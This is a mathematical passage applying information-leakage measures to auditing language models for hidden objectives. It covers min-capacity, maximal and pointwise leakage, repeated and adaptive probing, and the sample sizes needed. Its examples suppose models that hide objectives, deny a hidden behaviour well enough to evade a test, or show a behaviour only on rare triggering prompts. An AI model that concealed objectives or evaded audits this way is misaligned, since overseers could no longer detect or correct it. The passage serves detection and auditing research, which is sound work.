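If posterior vulnerability is an average over observations, noninterference follows, and monotonicity, data processing and convexity are equivalent. Anyone who accepts averaging, continuity and the rule that leakage is never negative must therefore be using some gain function. A cautious designer may prefer to use the worst observation instead of the average, as the original definition of differential privacy does, and then a weaker form of convexity is enough. Taking the midpoint between the best and worst observations does not work because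 it can make leakage negative. In one of the paper's examples, the observer's chance of guessing right is 0.9 beforehand and the midpoint afterwards is 0.75.

These axioms allow both guessing vulnerability and mutual information. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) add the requirement that an observation's benefit, defined as the reduction in expected loss, never increases when the secret is relabelled or when values that the observation cannot distinguish are merged. They prove that, for secrets with three or more possible values, only mutual information satisfies this requirement, up to a choice of unit.

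The gain in guessing probability fails the requirement because it can change when harmless objectives are merged. Suppose two harmless objectives have a probability of 30% each, a harmful one has 40%, and a probe reveals only whether the objective is harmful. The probe raises the chance of guessing the objective correctly from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points. If the harmless objectives are merged into one, the probe raises that chance from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points. The mutual information is 0.97 bits in both cases.

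This is a good argument for mutual information when nobody knows how the information will be used. An auditor who does know has little reason to accept the requirement, because a probe can be more useful for naming an objective than for detecting harm, or the reverse. Alvim and colleagues reject a related axiom, under which swapping the probabilities of two values makes no difference, because some bank accounts are more worth breaking into than others. Jiao and colleagues' result also doesn't extend to yes-or-no properties, because with only two values, any symmetric convex function satisfies their requirement, including the chance of a right guess.

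The measures so far are averages, but an auditor has usually seen one particular result. Comparing the vulnerability before and after that result can be misleading. In the auditor's test, a flag lowers the chance that the best guess is right from 90% to 53%, as if the auditor had lost information. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* attributes the problem to using one distribution both to choose an action and to judge it. It instead judges the old and new actions by the best available account of the truth, normally the posterior. By that standard a flag leaks nothing, because the best guess is "absent" with or without it. If accepting a bad model carries a loss of 10, a flag still doesn't reduce the expected loss, because the auditor would have rejected the model anyway. A result without a flag reduces the expected loss by 0.28, and the average reduction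 over all models is the 0.255 in the table.

The data-processing axiom says that further processing of an output cannot help an attacker on average, but it can help in a single run. In one of the paper's examples, a database gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question two-thirds of the time, and a second step then changes half of the "yes" outputs to "no". Suppose the truth is "no", the first step outputs "yes" and the second changes it to "no". An attacker who saw the first output would guess wrong, but one who saw only the final output would guess right.

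## What can be promised without knowing the prior?

Both min-entropy leakage and mutual information depend on the prior, and nobody knows how common hidden objectives are among deployed models. A developer who reports either figure is therefore also guessing the prior. Auditors who have measured a test's channel can instead report the most that the test could leak under any prior.

### The largest leakage under any prior

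A channel's min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage it has under any prior. The formula is short:

- min-capacity = log₂ of the sum over y of the maximum over x of C(x, y)

The maxima come from the columns of the channel table, so they don't depend on the prior. The formula follows from the definition of posterior vulnerability, V(X|Y), as the sum over y of the largest P(x) × C(x, y). No P(x) is greater than V(X), so each term is at most V(X) times the largest entry in column y. V(X|Y) is therefore at most V(X) times the sum of the column maxima. With a uniform prior, every P(x) equals V(X), so V(X|Y) equals this bound.

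For the auditor's test, the largest entries are 0.40 under "flag" and 0.95 under "no flag". They add up to 1.35, and log₂ 1.35 is 0.43 bits. The test cannot multiply the auditor's chance of guessing correctly by more than 1.35, however common the behaviour is.

The sum of the column maxima is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the rows are identical. A min-capacity of zero therefore means that the outputs are independent of the property, whereas a min-entropy leakage of zero does not guarantee this. The sum is also at most the number of possible outputs, since no entry is greater than 1. We therefore know, without measuring its channel, that a service that always answers with one of eight fixed replies can leak at most 3 bits.

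Mutual information has the same upper limit, because it is the average of log₂ (C(x, y) / P(y)), and an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The average of C(x, y) / P(y) is the sum, over all observations, of a weighted average of the entries in that observation's column, so it is at most the sum of the column maxima. A channel's Shannon capacity, its largest mutual information under any prior, is therefore never more than its min-capacity. The auditor's test has a Shannon capacity of 0.142 bits, about a third of its min-capacity. Issa and colleagues attribute the gap to reliability, because Shannon capacity reflects only what an observer can recover almost without error, while an observer can also benefit from a guess that is usually wrong.

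### Every non-negative gain function

As noted earlier, g-leakage can never exceed min-capacity if no gain is negative. This limit holds for every prior, and its discoverers called it the Miracle Theorem. The proof is much the same as for guessing. Posterior g-vulnerability is a sum of terms of the form P(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x). Replacing each C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column cannot lower the total, because no gain is negative. The column maxima then factor out, which leaves the prior g-vulnerability times their sum.

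Suppose the auditor must accept or reject each model, and one in ten is bad. Rejecting a bad model is worth 10, accepting a good one is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. Without the test, the best policy is to reject everything, for an average of 1 per model. The test raises the average to 1.255, a ratio below the theorem's limit of 1.35. If rejecting a bad model is worth 9 instead, the test raises the average from 0.9 to 1.215, and the ratio is exactly 1.35.

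Alvim and colleagues show in their 2014 paper on additive and multiplicative leakage that, for every prior that gives each value some probability, some gain function makes the leakage reach the min-capacity. This function rewards a right guess in inverse proportion to the value's prior probability, which cancels the prior out. If "present" has a 10% prior, a right guess of "present" earns nine times as much as a right guess of "absent". Their example of a cancer test has no min-entropy leakage, but it leaks 0.87 bits, its full min-capacity, if correctly guessing "cancer" is worth 124 times as much as correctly guessing "no cancer".

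The theorem fails if gains can be negative. Suppose the auditor in the 10-to-1 case pays a fee of 0.99 per model, with or without the test. The average gain falls from 1 to 0.01 without the test and from 1.255 to 0.265 with it, so the test now multiplies the average gain by 26.5, even though the fee doesn't change any of the auditor's decisions.

The difference between the two averages is still 0.255, but it doubles if every gain doubles, so no limit on it can hold for all gain functions. Alvim and colleagues therefore require that, for each action, the gains under different values of X differ by at most 1. For a known prior, the largest possible difference is then the average total variation distance between the prior and the posterior. For the auditor's test, this is 0.70 × a × (1 − a), where a is the share of models with the behaviour and 0.70 is twice the gap between the two flag rates.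 This gives 0.063 at a 10% prior and 0.175 at a 50% prior.

When the prior is unknown, the worst case for the difference is harder to find, because it need not be the uniform prior. In one of the paper's examples, seeing the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try by 33 percentage points when three secrets are equally likely, but by 40 points when one is impossible and the other two are equally likely. The paper proves that finding the worst prior for an observer with one guess is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for large tables. Issa and colleagues offer a cruder but simpler limit. If the chance of a right guess rises by a factor of at most 1.35, it rises by at most 1 − 1/1.35, or 26 percentage points.

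Ranking tests by their worst-case ratio can give the opposite order from ranking them by their worst-case difference. A test that always settles a yes-or-no property can at most double the chance of a right guess, and can add up to 50 percentage points to it. A test that reveals which of ten values is correct 30% of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, can multiply the chance by up to 3.7 but can add at most 27 percentage points.

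### Facts connected with the property

An observer may want to know something other than X. Someone who watches the timing of keystrokes, for instance, wants the password rather than the timings. Issa and colleagues let the observer guess any fact U that is connected with the output only through X, and assume that the designer does not know which fact it is. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor, over all such facts, by which seeing the output can raise the chance of a correct guess. It can be computed even though there are infinitely many such facts, because it has the same formula as min-capacity, with the rows for impossible values of X left out. It therefore depends on the prior only through which values of X are possible.

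The proof that some fact reaches the limit splits each value of X into pieces of equal probability. In the auditor's example, suppose that one developer made all the models with the behaviour, and that nine others made equal shares of the remaining 90%. Before the test, any guess at a model's developer is right 10% of the time. The auditor's best guess is the first developer after a flag, and any of the other nine otherwise. Correct guesses after a flag cover 4% of all models, and correct guesses without one cover 9.5%. The total is 13.5%, or 1.35 times the original chance. So at a 10% prior the test helps the auditor guess who made the model, though it does not help in guessing whether the model has the behaviour.

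The limit stays the same if observers choose what to guess after seeing the output, need only come close to the truth, or have several guesses. An investigator with ten guesses, as in *AuditBench*, is at most 1.35 times as likely to succeed with the auditor's test as without it. The limit also holds for observers who already know something about X, as long as this knowledge is connected with the output only through X. If X is a whole database, U can be a single entry, as *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) points out. A limit on what replies leak about a model's entire context therefore covers each appointment and password in it, even when the entries are correlated.

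### A property inferred from a symptom

Alvim and colleagues came to the question of connected facts through research on databases. Dalenius had proposed that a database should teach outsiders nothing about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. If someone already knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, statistics about Lithuanian women reveal his height. Alvim and colleagues prove that, whatever the correlation, indirect leakage about a fact outside a channel's input never exceeds the channel's min-capacity.

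This matters for auditors because many tests look for a symptom of a hidden objective. Suppose a test responds only to whether a model flatters its users, and flags 90% of flattering models and 10% of the others. Its column maxima sum to 1.8, so its min-capacity is 0.85 bits. An auditor who uses it to infer a hidden objective can improve the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most 1.8, even if nobody knows how flattery and the objective are related.

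If the relation between the objective and the behaviour is known, it also limits how much the test can reveal about the objective. Suppose that 60% of models with the objective flatter their users, and 20% of those without it. The min-capacity of this relation is log₂ 1.4, or 0.49 bits, which even a perfect detector of flattery could not exceed. The test then flags 58% of models with the objective and 26% of those without, for a min-capacity of log₂ 1.32, or 0.40 bits.

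These limits apply only when the test result depends on the objective solely through the symptom. If the objective also changes the replies in some other way that affects the score, the limits don't apply. When the condition holds, they cover even correlations that nobody has discovered yet. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which may be harmless to reveal today but not after medical research links it to a disease.

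*Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) derives limits for networks of many dependent variables using couplings, which are ways of generating the outputs for all values of X from shared random draws. Under any coupling, the average number of distinct outputs is at least the sum of the column maxima. For example, a tester could use the same random draw to test a model with the behaviour and a model without it. If the test flags both models in 5% of draws, only the first in 35% and neither in 60%, the average number of distinct results is 1.35. This equals the sum of the column maxima, so the limit is exact in this case.

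### A single observation

Maximal leakage is an average over observations, which can hide a rare but revealing one. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, compare two channels for three equally likely secrets:

| Secret | A: y₁ | A: y₂ | A: y₃ | B: y₁ | B: y₂ | B: y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
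| x₃ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The column maxima add up to 2 in both, so both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. But one time in six, channel A produces y₃, which reveals the secret completely. Channel B never makes any secret more than two-thirds likely. The paper proposes scoring each observation separately:

- pointwise maximal leakage of y = log₂ of the maximum over x of P(x | y) / P(x)

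This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which y can raise the chance of guessing any fact connected with X. The outputs of channel A have factors of 2, 1.5 and 3, so they score 1, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, while each output of channel B scores 1 bit. The average factor, weighted by how often each output occurs, is again 2.

In the auditor's example at a 10% prior, a flag raises the probability of the behaviour from 10% to 47%, which is a factor of 4.7, or 2.2 bits. The test's min-entropy leakage is zero because it measures success at a single guess about the behaviour, while the 2.2 bits measure the worst case over all goals. For example, a flag raises the chance of success from 10% to 47% for someone trying to name the model's developer, as in the earlier example.

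Pointwise leakage depends on the prior:

| Share of models with the behaviour | Factor after a flag | Leakage | Factor after no flag | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 | 2.9 bits | 1.004 | 0.005 bits |
| 10% | 4.7 | 2.2 bits | 1.04 | 0.05 bits |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.83 bits | 1.2 | 0.29 bits |
| 70% | 1.36 | 0.44 bits | 1.35 | 0.43 bits |

The weighted average of the two factors is 1.35 in every row. A flag matters most when the behaviour is rare, because a flag is most surprising then.

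Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon point out in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* that a single observation can score higher on such measures than learning the truth. At a 10% prior, learning for certain that a model lacks the behaviour scores 0.15 bits, but a mistaken flag on the same model scores 2.2 bits. A high score means that some value has become much more probable than before, whether or not it is the true one.

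A developer could promise a limit on the pointwise leakage of every output, or of all outputs except a rare few. Saeidian and colleagues found that the promise with exceptions can fail when someone processes the outputs further. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example where the limit is log₂ (10/9), or 0.15 bits, with exceptions 10% of the time. After processing, every output has a pointwise leakage of log₂ (6/5), or 0.26 bits.

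The same figures arise for a property with two equally likely values and four outputs. Two common outputs have a probability of 45% each, and each makes a different value 5/9 likely. Two rare outputs, at 5% each, reveal the value. Merging each rare output with the common one that favours the same value leaves two outputs, each of which makes a value 60% likely. Auditors merge outputs in this way when they sort a model's replies into bins. Saeidian and colleagues suggest a more robust promise, which limits the leakage of every event with at least a given probability, however someone groups or processes the outputs.

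### Pointwise leakage under every prior

A limit on pointwise leakage becomes much stricter when it must hold under every prior. Issa and colleagues proved that such a limit is equivalent to local differential privacy, a widely used standard that limits how much more likely an output can be under one value of X than under another. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. In the auditor's test, a flag is eight times as likely from a model with the behaviour as from one without, so the test scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A flag's pointwise leakage approaches 3 bits as the behaviour becomes rarer.

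If some output is possible under one value and impossible under another, the score is infinite. Grosse and colleagues consider the score too blunt. In their example, one channel has four secrets and four outputs, and each secret rules out one output and makes the other three equally likely. Another channel prints the secret. Both score infinity, though the first always leaves three candidates. Maximal leakage is 0.42 bits for the first channel and 2 bits for the second.

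As a compromise, Grosse and colleagues propose considering only priors that give every value at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 10%, an output can multiply a secret's probability by at most 3.3 in the first channel and 10 in the second. In the auditor's test, a flag can reveal at most 2.9 bits if we assume only that between 1% and 99% of models have the behaviour, and at most 2.2 bits if we assume between 10% and 90% do.

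A developer with data on the prior can narrow the range further. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) starts from an estimated prior, covers every prior within a set distance of it, and counts the chance that the true prior is farther away as a chance of failure. If the auditor's estimate is 10%, with a 5% chance of being off by more than two percentage points, a flag scores at most 2.4 bits unless the error is that large. But nobody has the confirmed cases needed to make such an estimate for hidden objectives in deployed models.

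### When worst-case limits are too loose

All these limits may allow far more leakage than would ever happen. At a 10% prior, guessing "absent" is right 90% of the time, and 1.35 times 90% is more than 100%. The limit therefore doesn't restrict how often guesses about the behaviour are right, even though the test doesn't improve them at all. If a channel with the same min-capacity carried information about a random four-digit code, the observer's chance of guessing the code would stay below 1.35 in 10,000. Min-capacity gives a useful guarantee for secrets that are hard to guess, which is where a small mutual information gives the weakest one.

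Continuous quantities are a more serious difficulty. Issa and colleagues show that if X and Y are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve together, maximal leakage is infinite unless they are independent. It is infinite even at a correlation of 0.1, where the mutual information is only 0.007 bits. This happens because an unbounded X has some value that makes each possible output about as likely as it can be, and maximal leakage is computed by summing these likelihoods over infinitely many outputs. The problem does not arise for most questions auditors ask, because they concern hidden properties with a finite number of values, and a property with n values cannot leak more than log₂ n bits.

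Maximal leakage can help a designer choose between defences even when the quantities involved are continuous. Issa and colleagues study a program that sends each keystroke over a network as soon as someone types it, so the timing gives clues about the text. One defence delays each packet by a random amount, and another collects packets and releases them at fixed intervals. In their model, random delays leak a third more than fixed intervals with the same average delay. Lengthening the random delays cannot reduce leakage below a fixed level, while lengthening the intervals can bring it as close to zero as desired. Coarser outputs generally have lower maximal leakage than noisier ones.

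Another reply to the objection is to assume a less extreme observer. Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, define a loss with an adjustable parameter, α, where q is the probability the observer gave to the true value:

- α-loss = α / (α − 1) × (1 − q^((α − 1) / α))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the forecaster's logarithmic loss, apart from the choice of unit. As α goes to infinity, it becomes 1 − q, the probability of a wrong guess. For values in between, the observer does best by raising each posterior probability to the power α and rescaling, which exaggerates the differences between them. With a 10% prior, an observer who sees a flag should assign "present" a probability of 47% when α is 1, 44% when it is 2, 24% when it is 10, and 0% when it is infinite.

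Maximal α-leakage measures how much the output helps such an observer, in the worst case over all facts connected with X. It equals mutual information when α is 1 and maximal leakage when α is infinite. For values above 1 and below infinity, it is the maximum over all priors of:

- α / (α − 1) × log₂ of the sum over y of (the sum over x of P(x) × C(x, y)^α)^(1/α)

For the auditor's test at a 10% prior, this gives:

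| α | Maximal α-leakage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 bits |
| just above 1 | 0.142 bits |
| 2 | 0.23 bits |
| 10 | 0.39 bits |
| infinity | 0.43 bits |

The values jump at the top of the table because only the one at α = 1 uses the actual prior. Just above 1, the measure uses the worst prior and equals the Shannon capacity.

*Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) places these measures in an older family of generalisations of mutual information, indexed by α, in which maximal leakage is the case α = ∞. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) defines an even broader family and proves that no measure in it exceeds maximal leakage. Choosing another measure from the family can therefore only lower the reported figure, and a developer who chose α = 2 would have to explain why it describes real observers. The choice of α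 does not always matter. Liao and colleagues found that the same way of altering data is best for every α above 1 when the published data must never differ from the original by more than a fixed amount.

Restricting the prior seems easier to defend than choosing α. Evidence could support or refute the claim that at least 1% of models have a behaviour, but it is hard to see what evidence would favour an α of 2 over an α of 10.

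## What happens as more questions are put to the same model?

An auditor who has run a test once can usually run it again. X, which is whether the model has the hidden behaviour, stays the same across runs, and only the results vary. The simplest assumption is that the results are independent given X. They are still correlated for someone who doesn't know X. In the auditor's test at a 10% prior, a flag on the first run raises the chance of a flag on the second from 8.5% to 21%, because it makes it more likely that the model has the behaviour.

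### How leakage adds up

Under this assumption, the mutual information from several runs is at most the sum of the single-run values. By the chain rule, a second run adds I(X; Y₂ | Y₁), which equals H(Y₂ | Y₁) − H(Y₂ | X, Y₁). Once X is known, the first result doesn't help predict the second, so the last term equals H(Y₂ | X). Since H(Y₂ | Y₁) is at most H(Y₂), the second run adds at most I(X; Y₂). Two runs of the auditor's test have 0.118 bits of mutual information, slightly less than 0.129 bits, which is twice the single-run value.

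The sum rule also holds for maximal leakage. For each pair of results, the formula takes the largest product C(x, y₁) × C(x, y₂) over all x, which cannot exceed the product of the two column maxima. In the auditor's test, these largest products add up to 1.54, below the limit of 1.35 × 1.35 = 1.82. Two runs therefore leak 0.63 bits, less than the 0.87 bits allowed by the sum rule.

Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021), in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information*, call these sum rules "weak" because the sum keeps growing even though the leakage is bounded. After 50 runs of the auditor's test, the maximal leakages add up to almost 22 bits, although the property is only one bit.

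Min-entropy leakage at a fixed prior doesn't obey even the weak rule. One run of the auditor's test leaks 0 bits at a 10% prior. The joint table for two runs is:

| Joint distribution | Two flags | One flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour present | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Behaviour absent | 0.00225 | 0.0855 | 0.81225 |

Vulnerability rises from 0.9 to 0.91375, the sum of the column maxima, so the leakage is 0.022 bits. Two flags change the best guess because they raise the odds of the behaviour to 64 to 9, but one flag is not enough.

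*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* gives a similar example, in which a test is right 90% of the time and one of the two values has a prior of 10%. The first run leaks nothing, and the second raises vulnerability from 0.9 to 0.972. With an even prior, the first run raises vulnerability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second adds nothing, because it either confirms the first result or cancels it.

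The same paper proves a limit for any prior. The leakage of a series is at most the sum of the single-run leakages plus, for each run after the first, the logarithm of the largest prior probability divided by the smallest. With an even prior the extra term is zero, so the sum rule holds. At a 10% prior the extra term is 3.17 bits per run, while learning the truth outright would leak only 0.152 bits. The limit is therefore too loose to help with a rare behaviour, and the auditor has to calculate the leakage of the whole series. A developer cannot conclude that a hundred questions would leak nothing because one such question leaks nothing.

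### Chernoff information

After many runs, the auditor can go by the share that ended in a flag. This share should be near 40% for a model with the behaviour and near 5% for a model without it. A series with about 18% flags is equally likely in both cases, so in the long run the auditor guesses wrong when chance puts the share on the wrong side of 18%. Chernoff information measures how quickly such accidents become rare. For two distributions P and Q:

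- Chernoff information = −log₂ of the minimum, over λ between 0 and 1, of the sum over y of P(y)^λ × Q(y)^(1−λ)

It is zero if P and Q are identical and infinite if they have no observation in common.

The connection with errors takes two steps. For each possible series of results, the auditor's chance of error is the smaller of two joint probabilities, a and b, and the smaller of two numbers is never more than a^λ × b^(1−λ). Since the runs are independent given X, adding up these products over all series of n runs gives the single-run sum to the power n, times a constant that depends on the prior. So:

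- probability of a wrong guess ≤ π^λ × (1 − π)^(1−λ) × 2^(−n × Chernoff information)

Here π is the prior probability of the value whose distribution is P. For the auditor's test, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.895 at λ = 0.57. The Chernoff information is therefore about 0.16 bits per run, so the error eventually halves about every six runs. At a 10% prior, the upper bound on the error is 0.26 × 0.895ⁿ. For 20 runs the bound is 2.8%, and the actual error is 0.7%.

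Small differences between models take far more runs to detect. If the test flagged 6% of models with the behaviour instead of 40%, the Chernoff information would be about 0.00035 bits, and the auditor would need roughly 460 times as many runs for the same reduction in error.

### One rate for every measure

The measures have different limits as the runs accumulate. Mutual information approaches the entropy of X, min-entropy leakage approaches its min-entropy, and maximal leakage approaches the logarithm of the number of possible values. Wu and colleagues proved that the gap between each measure and its own limit nevertheless shrinks at the same exponential rate. For the auditor's test at a 10% prior:

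| Runs | Vulnerability | Min-entropy leakage | Mutual information | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.022 | 0.118 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.946 | 0.072 | 0.237 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.112 | 0.349 | 0.901 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.152 | 0.468 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.152 | 0.469 | 1 |

Between 20 and 50 runs, the gaps for the three leakage measures shrink by factors of 34, 37 and 35. A rate of 0.16 bits per run alone would give a factor of 28. The rest comes from terms that change more slowly than an exponential and don't affect the long-run rate. Wu and colleagues warn that the upper and lower bounds in their proofs are often far apart for moderate numbers of observations, so an auditor with 20 runs should calculate the leakage directly, as in the table.

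The choice between min-entropy leakage and mutual information matters most when there are few observations. After one run of the test, mutual information is positive but min-entropy leakage is zero, whereas both are close to their limits after 50 runs.

If X has more than two values, the rate is the smallest Chernoff information among all pairs of values, because the pair that is hardest to tell apart takes the most runs to resolve. In the earlier example with two harmless objectives and one harmful one, probe A has identical rows for the harmless objectives. No number of runs can separate them, so the chance of naming the objective correctly never exceeds two thirds. Every pair of rows in probe B has a Chernoff information of 1 bit, and the chance of naming the wrong objective after n runs is 1 in 2ⁿ.

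Repetition can also change which probe is better. With one run, probe A gives a 69% chance of correctly judging whether the objective is harmful, and probe B gives 67%. With two runs, B is ahead by 83% to 78%. A's Chernoff information for this question is only 0.14 bits, so its disadvantage keeps growing with more runs. An auditor who can repeat a probe shouldn't choose between probes by their single-run scores.

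Taylor and colleagues extended the theorem to a broad class of measures, including g-leakage. For g-leakage, they prove that the gap closes at a rate of at least the minimum Chernoff information, but not that the two are equal. The rate may be higher because a gain function may not reward telling the hardest pair apart. For example, two nearly indistinguishable harmless objectives slow down an auditor who wants to name the objective, but not one who only wants to detect harm.

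They also cover pointwise measures, which score each series of results separately. With enough runs, pointwise maximal leakage approaches the surprisal of the true value. At a 10% prior, that is 3.32 bits for a model with the behaviour and 0.15 bits for one without. The distribution of scores approaches its limit at the same Chernoff rate, but an individual score can fall as results accumulate. In one of their examples, half the participants in a survey have a criminal record, and the published answers are wrong one time in six. Someone who sees "no" for a participant is five-sixths sure that the participant has no record, but a second answer of "yes" brings the odds back to even.

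### How many questions are enough?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) argue in *Bits Leaked per Query* that inferring a property from a language model's replies with an error of at most ε requires at least log₂(1/ε) / I questions, where I is the mutual information between the property and one reply.

This rule is wrong as stated. Suppose a property has two equally likely values and every reply reveals the true one. Then I is 1 bit and a single question leaves no error, but the rule requires seven questions for an error of 1%, and more for smaller errors. The rule also fails for the auditor's test, where at a 10% prior it requires 103 runs for an error of 1%, but 19 are enough.

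The mistake is in the last step of the proof. After N questions, the remaining entropy is at least H(X) − N × I, and by Fano's inequality it cannot exceed a term that depends on the error ε. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this term is less than log₂ (1/ε), and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂ (1/ε). But it follows only that N × I is more than H(X) − log₂ (1/ε), which is a weaker requirement the smaller ε is.

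For a property with two values, the correct version is:

- N ≥ (H(X) − h(ε)) / I

For the auditor's test and an error of 1%, this requires at least 6 runs. That minimum never rises above 8, however small the error, because 8 × 0.065 bits already exceeds the entropy of X. The number of extra runs needed for greater accuracy depends instead on Chernoff information. When the number of runs is large, each halving of the error takes about 6 more, while Kaneko and Baldwin's rule would require about 15.

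They also derive a version for a property with K equally likely values, and this one is sound for independent questions:

- N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I

The derivation treats the total information as exactly N × I. The true total may be lower, but the proof needs only the upper limit. Suppose that each reply has 0.1 bits of mutual information with a random four-digit code. Guessing the code with 90% success then takes at least 110 questions. Raising the target to 99.9% increases the minimum only to 123, because the minimum depends mainly on the size of the secret.

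### When the answers share a cause of error

Independence is a strong assumption for language models. A model that always picks its most likely next word will give much the same reply to the same prompt every time. Even if the wording varies, the model's training may cause the same mistake in every run.

Suppose that 30% of the models with the behaviour have learned to deny it so well that the test flags them in 5% of runs, the same rate as for models without it, and that the test flags the other 70% in 55% of runs. One run still flags 40% of all the models with the behaviour, so every single-run figure stays the same. But no number of runs can distinguish the models that deny the behaviour from those that lack it, so as runs increase, vulnerability approaches 0.97 instead of 1, and mutual information approaches 0.28 bits instead of 0.469.

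In the extreme case, each model gives the same result every time, so further runs add no information. An auditor who assumed the runs were independent would be 88% sure of the behaviour after two flags, but the correct figure is still 47%, the same as after one flag.

One solution is to include the cause of the error in the property X. If X can be "absent", "present and open" or "present and denied", the runs are again independent given X. The rows for "absent" and "present and denied" are identical, so the test can never tell these two cases apart. To use this solution, the auditor has to know about the cause, or at least test each planted model several times and notice that the results cluster.

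Dependence can also make a series more revealing than its parts, as in the earlier example of the encrypted bit and its key. Issa and colleagues prove a limit that covers this case:

- maximal leakage of both replies ≤ leakage of the first + the largest leakage of the second, given any particular first reply

For the encrypted bit and its key, this gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is exact. The auditor must measure the second reply separately for each possible first reply, which is much more work than measuring it once.

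### Choosing the next question

Investigators usually choose each question in light of earlier replies. Suppose a hidden behaviour has one of two triggering topics and takes one of two forms, with all four combinations equally likely. A general question reveals the topic half the time and otherwise gets no answer. A question about a particular topic reveals the form if that topic is the trigger, and otherwise gets a random answer. Whichever question the investigator asks first, its answer has half a bit of mutual information with the behaviour.

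An investigator who asks the general question first and learns the topic can then ask about that topic and gain a full bit. If the general question gets no answer, the next question gains half a bit. The second question therefore adds 0.75 bits on average, for a total of 1.25, although two questions from a fixed list could provide at most 1. Kaneko and Baldwin's proof for adaptive questioning assumes that no question can add more than the best question would reveal under the original prior, but earlier answers change the investigator's probabilities. Limiting each question's contribution to its Shannon capacity instead would repair this step.

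Maximal leakage avoids the problem because the only part of the prior that affects it is which values are possible. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) shows that if each question leaks at most a certain amount whatever the earlier replies were, the whole conversation leaks at most the sum of those amounts. In the example with topics, the general question leaks log₂ 1.5 bits and the question about a topic leaks 1 bit, so together they can multiply the chance of a right guess by at most 3. The investigator reaches this limit, raising the chance from 1/4 to 3/4. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) proves a similar sum rule for developers who specify in advance which fact to protect.

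Esposito and colleagues study a different danger of adaptive work. An analyst who chooses a statistical test after looking at the data will find more false results. They prove that this multiplies the chance of a false discovery by at most 2 to the power of the leakage from the data to the choice of test. If an auditor looks at a set of replies and then picks one of eight ways to score them, a false-alarm rate of 1% can rise to at most 8%.

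How much adaptive questioning helps depends on the system. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, describe N envelopes, one of which contains a secret bit while each of the others contains the number of that envelope. Someone who reads each note before choosing the next envelope needs to open at most two, while someone who chooses all the envelopes in advance may have to open N − 1.

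They also show that a fixed list of questions can always reveal at least as much as an adaptive strategy if it is long enough. If the adaptive strategy asks at most l questions in a row, drawn from h different ones, a list that repeats each of the h questions l times is sufficient. This holds for any measure based on a continuous, concave uncertainty function, including Shannon entropy and the probability of error, if the system keeps no memory between questions. With no limit on the number of questions, the two approaches have the same maximum leakage, which depends only on which values of X no question can distinguish. The guarantee for fixed lists is practical for a small database with three possible queries, but much less useful for a language model, because the list grows with h, which can be enormous.

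The total leakage about a fixed property is limited, but an assistant may keep receiving new secrets during a long interaction. Mestel proves that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the maximum leakage grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the interaction. A fast algorithm can determine which, and Mestel suggests treating linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe. Mestel left open the corresponding question for probabilistic systems, which include most language models.

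### Behaviour that rarely shows

A model may behave normally on almost every input and reveal its property only on a few. Suppose a behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000, is unmistakable when it appears, and never appears in models without the property. If the auditor draws each prompt at random, the Chernoff information is 0.00014 bits per prompt. With a 10% prior probability that the model has the property, 1,000 prompts raise vulnerability from 0.9 to 0.91, and 10,000 raise it to 0.963. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 23,000 prompts. A fixed list of 100 prompts probably contains none that trigger the behaviour, in which case repeating the list won't help.

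Searching more cleverly may not help either. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that, for a system described by a logical formula, deciding whether any single question reveals anything about the secret is NP-hard. Their proof uses a system that outputs its secret bit if the input satisfies a certain formula, and outputs 0 otherwise. Finding a revealing question then means finding an input that satisfies the formula, which is NP-hard in general. The envelopes were easy because every wrong one contained directions to the right one. If a model's ordinary replies contain no such clues, the investigator learns from them only which prompts to rule out.

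## How are the measures estimated, and what does a failed probe show?

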